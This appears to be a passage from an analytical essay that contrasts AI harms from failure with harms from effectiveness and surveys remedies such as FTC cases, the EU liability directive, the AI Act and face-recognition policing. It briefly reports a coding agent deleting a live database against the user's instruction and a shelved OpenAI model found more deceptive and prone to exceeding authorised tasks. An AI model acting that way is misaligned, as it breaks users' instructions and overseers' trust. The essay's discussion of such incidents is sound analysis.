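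Raji and colleagues' dismissal of fears about losing control of AI as "extremely premature" is the judgement that has dated most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. It also says that agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human help) could by then reliably do some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from jobs of under ten minutes a year earlier.

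By November 2026, agents were estimated to complete much longer tasks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reproduces measurements by the research group METR of the longest tasks that agents complete half the time, with a warning that estimates beyond 16 hours are very uncertain. Succeeding half the time is a lower standard than reliability, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But agents that can do such work can pursue a stated goal, which Raji and colleagues had doubted.

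Vinsel's example is outdated in a more limited way. Chatbots have shifted people's opinions by several points in large experiments, so machine persuasion is no longer just a sales claim. But those experiments tested conversations rather than recommendation algorithms, and they don't make Cambridge Analytica's personality scores any better.

The advice to check whether a particular product works still holds. One model's ability to solve Olympiad problems is not evidence that an unrelated program can recognise welfare fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" even for the most capable models, meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

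Some sceptics still rely on older evidence. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls AI a "parlor trick". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, so fluent text creates the illusion of a thinking machine. Sellers then use that illusion to make quite different products, also called AI, seem credible. As evidence that these products are unreliable, she cites Raji and colleagues, whose cases end in 2021.

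Bender's account may well explain why people trust chatbots too much. It cannot explain a correct mathematical proof, which a checker can verify without imagining a mind behind it. She also doubts that high test scores show an ability to reason, but many harms, such as those from working malicious code, don't depend on whether the system that produced them can reason.

Other parts of Bender's article do not depend on AI failing. She argues that automated decisions make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because so many people are involved in building, buying and using the software. She also cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who distinguishes a weapon's accuracy in hitting its target from an army's accuracy in choosing whom to target. Even perfect aim would not protect people the army was wrong to target. In November 2026, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender said that regulators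 should attend to "real harms" to the environment, labour, education and healthcare (KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026)). The harms to the environment and labour, at least, could grow if AI works well and companies use more of it.

In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green of the University of Michigan goes further. He argues that hype does damage by helping the industry gather power and resources, spread AI quickly through every sector, and leave the public little say in where the technology goes, rather than by misdescribing AI. A true account of what AI can do might serve the industry just as well. Green's argument would therefore still hold if AI improved enough to refute critics who said only that it doesn't work.

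In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduces his interview with the computer scientist by asking whether talk of an AI apocalypse is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Companies may well profit from making AI sound dangerous. That motive does not show that the danger is imaginary, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell.

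### Does harm grow with capability?

Hoffmann concluded in October 2025 that the risk of harm had so far correlated "only weakly" with what a model can do. She did not calculate a correlation, but based this on the many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems, such as the formula Arkansas used to set hours of home care for disabled people. The formula mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the hours wrong for more than 19% of those in the programme.

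Such cases prove that weak systems can do serious harm, but they do not rule out that stronger ones do more. Simple systems have been in use for longer and in more places, so they would appear often in the database even if each one were fairly safe. A proper comparison would need figures for harm per decision, or per user, at different levels of capability, and nobody has them.

Events since then suggest a closer connection, at least for cyberattacks. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described criminals and state-backed hackers as already using general-purpose AI, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy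 regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is almost eight times as many a day, and AI probably played a part in many of the breaches.

The British findings also support some of what Hoffmann says. The attackers did not need the most advanced models, because they combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They used existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The harm depended on capable models becoming cheap and on how carelessly the victims had protected themselves, so a rule that applied only to the largest models would have missed much of it.

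Failures can also become more harmful as AI improves, because people trust better systems with more tasks and more access. The World Internet Conference cites a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. A chatbot that could only suggest code could not have deleted the database. Errors can also become more numerous. If better models make a fifth as many errors per task but people give them ten times as many tasks, the total number of errors doubles.

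Not every harm from AI that works too well grows with capability, either. A much better hiring algorithm would make up for the lost second opinion, and much better translation software could create more work for translators than it took away. Mökander and Schroeder's prediction fits best where a system's purpose conflicts with other people's interests, as in fraud, or where people object to the control itself.

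### Systems that each work well

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry about effective AI from single systems to whole societies. It argues that people could lose most of their influence over the world even if no AI malfunctions, rebels or seeks power.

The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed them as workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If AI can do most of that work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to use it, and those that refuse will tend to lose out to those that don't. The institutions then depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them, though each change may look like an improvement at the time.

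Taxation shows how this could happen. Mökander and Schroeder note that citizens who pay taxes are more likely to demand representation, and that governments in need of revenue have stronger reasons to make concessions. Suppose a state gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on workers. A general strike would threaten most of its budget. If AI replaces most of the workers and the state taxes the companies that own the AI instead, so that workers' taxes bring in only 10%, a strike would threaten very little of the budget, even if the tax office worked perfectly throughout.

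Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses could reinforce one another. Citizens usually rely on government to restrain powerful companies and on independent media to expose bad government. If companies that no longer need many workers fund both government and the media, both protections become weaker just as people need them more.

By the test, this would be effectiveness harm on the largest scale, since it would come faster if the systems worked better. It would barely show up in an incident database, because there might be no single day when people lost control. Li and colleagues, who study only harms that have already happened, likewise warn that existing harms can accumulate into more serious damage to democracy.

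The argument is a forecast, and its steps are open to doubt. It requires AI to outcompete people at nearly everything that gives them bargaining power, and the evidence on jobs is still mixed. Citizens might keep control through votes or shared ownership even when nobody needs their labour. Norway has drawn much of its public revenue from oil for decades and remains a democracy, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Mökander and Schroeder suggest that AI could also help democratic deliberation by combining citizens' views about which goals technology should serve.

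Green and Kulveit et al. fear similar results for different reasons. Green argues that hype can spread AI and concentrate power whether or not the claims are true, while Kulveit et al. argue that the pressure comes from AI that actually outperforms people. Evidence that AI performs poorly would weaken the argument from Kulveit et al. but not Green's, because an institution can hand its decisions to a bad system, as Michigan did with MiDAS.

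## Which remedies fit which kind of harm

Someone who loses a benefit because a program made a mistake needs a better program, or an official who will overrule it. Someone whose rent rises because pricing software works well needs something else, since better software might raise the rent further. Most remedies do much more about one kind of harm than about the other:

| Remedy | Effect on failure harm | Effect on effectiveness harm |
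|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits | Reveal errors that developers can correct | Find no error to correct |
| Certification | Keeps products below a standard off the market | Admits products that meet the standard |
| Appeals | Reverse wrong decisions | Uphold decisions that follow the rules |
| Rules against deceptive claims | Stop sellers promising what a product cannot do | Do not apply to true claims |
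| Warranty | Gives the buyer money back | Does not apply, since the buyer got what the seller promised |
| Product liability | Compensates people whom an unsafe product injures | Reaches some injuries from unsafe designs |
| Bans on purposes | End the errors, along with any benefits | End the use, however accurate the system |
| Limits on scale | Leave the error rate unchanged | Reduce how much depends on one system |
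| Public choice of objectives | Cannot make a system work | Can change or reject the goal |
| Competition law | Does little directly | Stops some uses of working software against customers or rivals |
| Compensation for losers | Pays for errors without correcting them | Pays for losses that the system goes on causing |

Hoffmann draws a similar conclusion from her study of AI incidents. She writes that testing and performance standards can reduce failures but do not make up for the limits of human oversight, and that security measures against misuse do not address the bad side effects of systems that work.

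### Tests, certificates and appeals

A test compares what a system does with what it should do. Raji and colleagues recommend borrowing a method from aerospace, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail, what would happen if it did, and whether anyone would notice. For a benefits system, one entry might describe a lost document that makes the program treat an applicant as uncooperative, so that she loses her income and nobody checks. The engineers can then add a check. But the list covers only failures, so the method would find nothing wrong with a tracking tag that a stalker uses successfully.

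Auditors can also measure wider effects, such as how rents change after landlords adopt pricing software. These measurements could reveal effectiveness harm, but the developer would not learn from them what to repair. Someone with authority over landlords would still have to decide whether to allow the software.

Companies rarely publish their internal audits, and Raji and colleagues think self-regulation is far from adequate because companies have a conflict of interest. Certification deals with this by requiring a test before a product can be sold. A long record of failures can be a sign that products are being checked. Raji and colleagues note that AI failures are most visible in healthcare, partly because medicine already had rigorous procedures for evaluating products.

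Tests catch errors that affect many people, while appeals catch errors in individual cases, but only if people appeal. Few patients do when Medicare Advantage insurers deny them coverage. Appeals are also decided under the existing rule. If a camera correctly recorded a driver at 2 mph over the limit, an appeal court can reduce her fine only if the law allows exceptions.

### Existing law and broken products

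Raji and colleagues argue that lawmakers need little new law for AI that fails, writing that "[w]here AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". Questions about discrimination and fair procedure can be hard, but a product that doesn't work resembles other faulty products, which courts and regulators have long dealt with.

In the United States, much of this authority belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. It can act against any misleading claim that matters to consumers, without proving that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. The claim can be implicit, as when a product's design suggests a function it lacks.

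The FTC has used this power repeatedly since September 2024, when it announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In November 2024 the FTC acted against Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools and allegedly exaggerated what the scanners could detect. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

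In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had claimed that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. Independent tests on general text found 53% accuracy, little better than chance. The FTC said Workado had trained the software to classify only academic writing. Its order required the company to have evidence for its claims, and the FTC didn't have to decide whether anyone should use such detectors.

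The FTC's case against Rytr, whose product worked, ended differently. The company sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of instruction. The FTC objected that subscribers could use it to flood websites with false reviews, a problem that a better writing assistant would have made worse. The commissioners had voted unanimously against DoNotPay but split three to two over Rytr. Their order barred the company from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the facts did not show a violation and that the order burdened innovation in AI.

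The FTC also has a broader power over "unfair" practices, which does not require a product to fail. Raji and colleagues explain that a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. That definition could cover much effectiveness harm. But the agency has to weigh benefits against injuries, and people dispute that balance far more than whether a detector is 98% accurate. Raji and colleagues describe the power over unfairness as more controversial than the power over deception.

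Warranty law is a narrower remedy. In the United States, a sale of goods usually carries an implied promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows the buyer needs them for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement, the promise covers that purpose too. A buyer of useless software can recover roughly what it cost. Warranty law therefore does more for a state that buys a faulty fraud detector than for the people the detector accuses.

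Those people may have other claims. Raji and colleagues point out that a public agency must not make arbitrary decisions, and that a program that doesn't work gives it no sound basis for deciding. Similarly, an employer whose hiring software puts one group at a disadvantage has to show that the software predicts job performance well enough. Better predictions therefore strengthen the employer's defence, even if the disadvantage remains.

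### Europe's new product liability rules

Product liability lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer, whether or not they bought the product. In 2022 Raji and colleagues reported that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States, partly because courts doubted that software was a "product".

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes that doubt in the European Union. It defines software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product and treats developers as manufacturers. They are liable without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Older software stays under the previous rules,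 but it counts as a new product if an update or an AI system's own learning changes it substantially.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This would be very hard for someone who cannot see inside an AI system, so the directive makes it easier. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Such rules could have helped Idaho's Medicaid recipients, who at first learned only that the formula applied to them was a trade secret.

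But they could not have used this directive to recover lost benefits. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. The directive therefore excludes most of the harm that MiDAS, SyRI and Amsterdam's Smart Check did or could have done, as well as a coding agent's deletion of a company database in 2025. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which will be liable for injuries but not for money that an agent loses. Victims may still be able to claim under other laws, including contract and data protection law.

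Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, which the directive expressly separates from fitness for use. A translation program that gets half its words wrong may be useless without being defective in this sense. A program may also do everything its maker claims and still be defective because its design is dangerous. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by listing every possible danger in a warning.

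Each member state also has to make the directive national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

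An exploding charger causes harm by failing, so it is a poor model for AI that causes harm by working. Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) argues that recent incidents have made this gap more pressing. Under the new directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so damage done by an unreleased model during a test could be excluded.

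### Remedies for systems that work

When an AI system causes harm by working as intended, a government can restrict what people use it for, how widely they use it, or who chooses its goal. The government can also make someone compensate the people who lose out. None of these measures requires anyone to find a fault in the system.

The simplest remedy is a ban, which Hoffmann recommends where society considers the intended harm unacceptable, as with apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Where society accepts some harm, as in defence and policing, she recommends clear rules on when officials may rely on AI, named people who are responsible for each decision, and independent bodies that can investigate. A ban also prevents harm from errors, but if testing could fix those errors, it may mean losing a useful system.

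Limits on scale leave a system in use but reduce how much depends on it. Suppose that ten employers use the same hiring software, and that its seller truthfully states that it wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. Each good applicant has a 10% chance of rejection by all ten employers, because the software makes the same mistake every time. If a law let at most five of them use the same product, and the other five bought an equally accurate rival that made independent mistakes, that chance would fall to 1%. In practice the drop would be smaller, because rival products often learn from similar data and make similar mistakes. The limit would not change the error rate, so a good applicant would still face an average of one wrong rejection in ten applications. Deliberate inefficiency, such as requiring an officer to issue each ticket in person, also limits scale.

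Letting the public choose a system's objectives addresses the complaint that it pursues the wrong goal. Mökander and Schroeder suggest making new technologies subject to democratic acceptance, but add that democracy does not solve everything, because people in the minority can experience majority rule as another impersonal force. Choosing a goal also does not help a system reach it. Amsterdam's Participation Council could object that scoring every welfare applicant was disproportionate, but only a pilot could show that the model was no better than caseworkers.

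Competition law can reach software that works as its owner wants. Hoffmann describes accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own brands. If the accusations are true, the algorithms worked as intended, and more effective ones would have taken more sales from rivals. Renters also used competition law against RealPage. Competition law usually requires proof that companies agreed to act together or that a dominant company abused its position, so it may not cover pricing programs that learn to keep prices high by themselves. It also does not prohibit a company from competing honestly with a bad product.

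Compensation means paying the people who lose from a system while keeping it in use. In the example of so-so translation software, the customers' entire savings would replace only about 5% of the translators' lost wages. The software company would have to pay the rest, and it could afford to only if the software cost very little to run. The excellent software brought translators more work, so they would need much less help. A government may therefore find it hardest to fund compensation from the gains of automation when those gains are smallest.

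According to the product liability directive, some EU countries compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective. A similar fund for AI would have to decide whose losses count, and a translator's gradual loss of customers is harder to identify than a medicine's side effects.

### The AI Act's two approaches

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits, to be consistent and to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must state that level in the instructions, which gives buyers a specific claim to check and makes failures easier to prove. But the Act sets no general minimum for accuracy. Fraud software that is 95% accurate may still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

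Article 5 bans some uses of AI however accurate the system is. One is social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or personality and leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to what was rated. A government that denied a family housing because a parent was often rude to neighbours could not defend itself by proving that its rating was accurate. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these bans, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

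The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban reflects concerns both about AI that works too well and about AI that fails to work as advertised. Emotion recognition systems infer feelings from a person's face, voice or other physical signs. A company could use one to check whether call-centre staff sound cheerful, and a school could use one to see which pupils look bored.

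The recital that explains the ban gives two main reasons. The first is that the scientific basis is doubtful, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even in the same person over time. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, and monitoring their emotions is intrusive. Raji and colleagues quote similar doubts about the science from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who criticised such systems for using oversimplified categories of emotion and assuming that expressions mean the same thing everywhere.

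Suppose a system could recognise boredom or irritation correctly in 99% of cases, for people of every background. The harm from misreadings would almost disappear. A call-centre worker would no longer lose a bonus because the software mistook her accent for irritation. But the system would reveal when she really was irritated, which she might have good reason to hide from a manager who could dismiss her. She could not easily refuse to be monitored, and a pupil would find it even harder. The argument from power would become stronger, because people could no longer reject the readings as unreliable.

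The limits of the ban also suggest that power is the main reason for it. A shop may still use emotion recognition on its customers, although the Act classes such systems as high-risk. The science is no better in a shop than in an office, so weak science cannot explain why the Act treats the two differently. A customer who dislikes being watched can go elsewhere more easily than an employee can, though only if she knows the shop is watching her. The exception for medical and safety uses also supports this reading, since the doubts about the science apply to therapy too.

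If the science improved, the banned systems would also have benefits they lack now, and the case for the ban would have to outweigh them. A teacher could notice a confused pupil who was too shy to ask for help, and an employer could spot exhaustion before someone fell ill. A legislature might then reasonably allow some uses, for instance if only the pupil and her teacher saw the results. This could matter in practice because the Commission must regularly review the list of bans. A seller with a convincing accuracy study could answer the scientific objection but not the one about power, so the ban would be more secure if its supporters relied mainly on the objection about power.

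Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems that produce images of child sexual abuse. This ban, the EU's newest, is not based on doubts about the systems' accuracy.

The law that added this ban, the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The Act already forbids employers to monitor emotions, but its accuracy requirements for software that ranks job applicants will not apply until December 2027. Kokalari's full set of rules has been enacted, but much of the part that deals with failure is not yet in force.

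### Suing over products that work as designed

Thousands of young Americans have sued social media companies over products that work as designed. They claim that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked and harmed their mental health (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*). If the allegations are true, features that held their attention even better would have harmed them more.

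In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, arguing that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

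The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company liable for a design that worked, but it doesn't settle the law. The case was a "bellwether", a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that most later test cases have ended in settlements. Meta settled with two teenagers in October, and Snap settled with them on 2 November, just before opening statements. In August, Meta had also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general. Settlements set no precedent and include no admission of liability.

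Companies may still change their designs to avoid such bills. The Los Angeles proceedings alone include more than 3,000 cases, and if every claimant won $6 million, the total would exceed $18 billion, though many would probably win less or lose. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially because it is hard to prove that a particular feature caused someone's illness. Proving this is harder when the product works, because there is no malfunction to connect with the injury and the claimant has to separate the effect of endless scrolling from everything else in a teenager's life.

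European claimants might find this easier. The new directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, lists a product's design among the things a court must consider, and relaxes the burden of proof when causation is technically complex. A court could decide that an app designed to make children use it compulsively lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. No court has yet applied the directive to such an app, and a company could argue that the public already knows social media can be hard to stop using.

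Lawsuits over chatbots mix the two kinds of harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping a woman alive. This is failure harm if OpenAI claimed that its medical answers were reliable, because sound advice would have avoided the harm. Another plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions because it lacked safeguards (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Always going along with users may be what keeps them talking to a chatbot, so this complaint resembles those about endless scrolling. It is failure harm only if OpenAI promised that the chatbot would protect vulnerable users.

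In a Florida case that raises the question of misuse, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

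American courts have become more willing to treat chatbots as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old user. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it affects people almost entirely through what it says. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

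### Holding back a model and limiting all models

OpenAI has recently provided an example of each kind of remedy. In September 2026 it shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

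This is a remedy for failure. OpenAI had a standard, the model missed it, and a model that met the standard could replace it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision was costly, which is some evidence that the company took its tests seriously, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged the result. Certification by an outside body would remove that conflict of interest.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposed limits would hold back a model because of how capable it was, even if it behaved perfectly in every test, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra would have been acceptable if it had behaved better.

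The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports a suggestion to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies would also have to persuade competition authorities to tolerate an agreement between rivals to hold back their products.

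The proposal addresses harms from AI that fails as well as harms from AI that works too well, because companies could raise each limit once they had shown that their safeguards worked. If the main danger is that people lose control of a model, the limits give engineers time to prevent that failure. They would do less about the harm Kulveit and colleagues fear, where people lose influence because obedient and reliable AI can do their work, since adequate safeguards would not restore those people's bargaining power.

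## When repairing one harm worsens the other: the case of face recognition

Making an AI system more accurate reduces the harm from its errors, but it can also lead people to use the system more widely, which increases any harm it does when it works. Face recognition may be an example. In 2018 researchers showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes about some groups than others. Companies reduced those errors, and police forces now scan hundreds of thousands of faces in the street.

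### What *Gender Shades* found

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They found that light-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two existing collections of test photographs, so software could score well on those collections while doing badly on everyone else. They assembled a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. In 2017 the three products had these error rates:

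| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's software misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, where random guessing would misclassify about half, and almost no lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only the overall error rate of 12.1% would not have known this. The European parliaments' pictures tended to be sharper, which could have explained some of the gap, but *Gender Shades* reports much the same pattern among South African members alone, whose photographs were consistently good.

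All three companies released new versions within seven months. By August 2018 the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Mökander and Schroeder cite this as an example of a failure that developers can repair. They infer from the speed of the improvement that the problem came from careless development rather than from the technology itself.

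The companies repaired little beyond what the auditors had measured. In *Saving Face* (2020), Deborah Raji, who later led the study of AI functionality, joined Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues in testing products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft's and Amazon's products had already been publicly audited on guessing gender, and the gap between the best and worst groups on that task was at most half a percentage point. For Clarifai, which had not been audited on it, the gap was 19 points. But when Microsoft's and Amazon's products estimated age, the gap was about 29 points.

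Raji and colleagues also question whether companies should have put their effort into this task. Software that sorts everyone into men and women can reinforce stereotypes and exclude people who are neither, even when an auditor would mark its answer correct. Auditors can make the task seem normal by publishing error rates for it.

### From guessing gender to identifying suspects

Police forces mostly want to identify people, a task *Gender Shades* did not test. Face recognition software compares a new photograph with stored ones, gives each pair a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is high enough. A false positive is a reported match between photographs of two different people.

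In December 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a study of how these errors vary with sex, age, and race or country of birth across 189 algorithms. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, their false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

The best algorithms have improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest identification tests, including a search among 12 million people. It said its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, and that it was in the top tier for fairness in false positives. These are one supplier's best results, and a police force that still uses an old algorithm will still get that algorithm's errors. NIST's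 *FRTE Demographics*, which tracks differences between groups, reports that missed matches depend strongly on image quality. The same software may therefore do worse with a camera on a busy street than in a test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests from face recognition errors in the United States as of March 2026. There may be more, because people may never learn that software led the police to them. In one case, police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A better algorithm might have prevented her arrest, but an officer could also have prevented it by comparing her with the footage.

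The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. False matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl, and federal regulators then barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted that false positives were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. A temporary ban makes sense as a remedy for failure, since the software may be much better by the time the ban ends, but it does not settle whether a pharmacy should identify everyone who walks in.

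The Metropolitan Police ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. Software compared passers-by with a watchlist of people the police were looking for, and nearby officers stopped those it matched. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. In June the force announced it would put such cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year.

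Mark Rowley, the force's commissioner, argued that policing will fail unless it can keep up with criminals' use of technology (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). Critics replied that the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation (Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026)). The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using the technology until Parliament has passed a law on it, and points to a man police wrongly arrested after a match. The 173 arrests are evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but we can't tell from them how many of those people officers would have found anyway, or how many other people officers stopped by mistake.

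A trial on London's railways had a very different result. Police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Perhaps few wanted people were travelling, or the watchlist was short. The police may also have required a very high similarity score before the software reported a match, which would have reduced false alerts but missed more of the people they wanted.

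It is hard to say how much of this expansion is due to better accuracy. Rowley's case is based on crime and tight budgets. At first, finding errors helped opponents of face recognition. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville restricted or banned it, and during the protests over racism in June 2020, IBM left the market while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The connection between accuracy and use is clearer in some proposed laws. Raji and colleagues report that several US proposals would have made results from audits like *Gender Shades* a condition for approving the technology. Under such a law, a company that corrected its errors would remove the main obstacle to selling its product.

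### One million faces, then 20 million

The number of false alerts depends on the error rate and on how many faces the cameras scan:

false alerts = innocent people scanned × false positive rate

In a crowd where almost everyone is innocent, the number of innocent people is close to the total. Suppose a police force starts with one million scans and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The supplier then cuts that rate to 1 in 10,000, and because the system now seems acceptable, the force expands it to 20 million scans:

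| | Faces scanned | False positive rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| More accurate system | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| More accurate system, after expansion | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 |

The software now produces a tenth as many false alerts per scan, but it runs twenty times as many scans, so tracking has grown twentyfold and the total number of false alerts has doubled. If the extra scans reach new people, each person's risk of a false alert is a tenth of what it was, but far more people face that risk. If the cameras scan the same commuters twenty times as often, each commuter's risk doubles.

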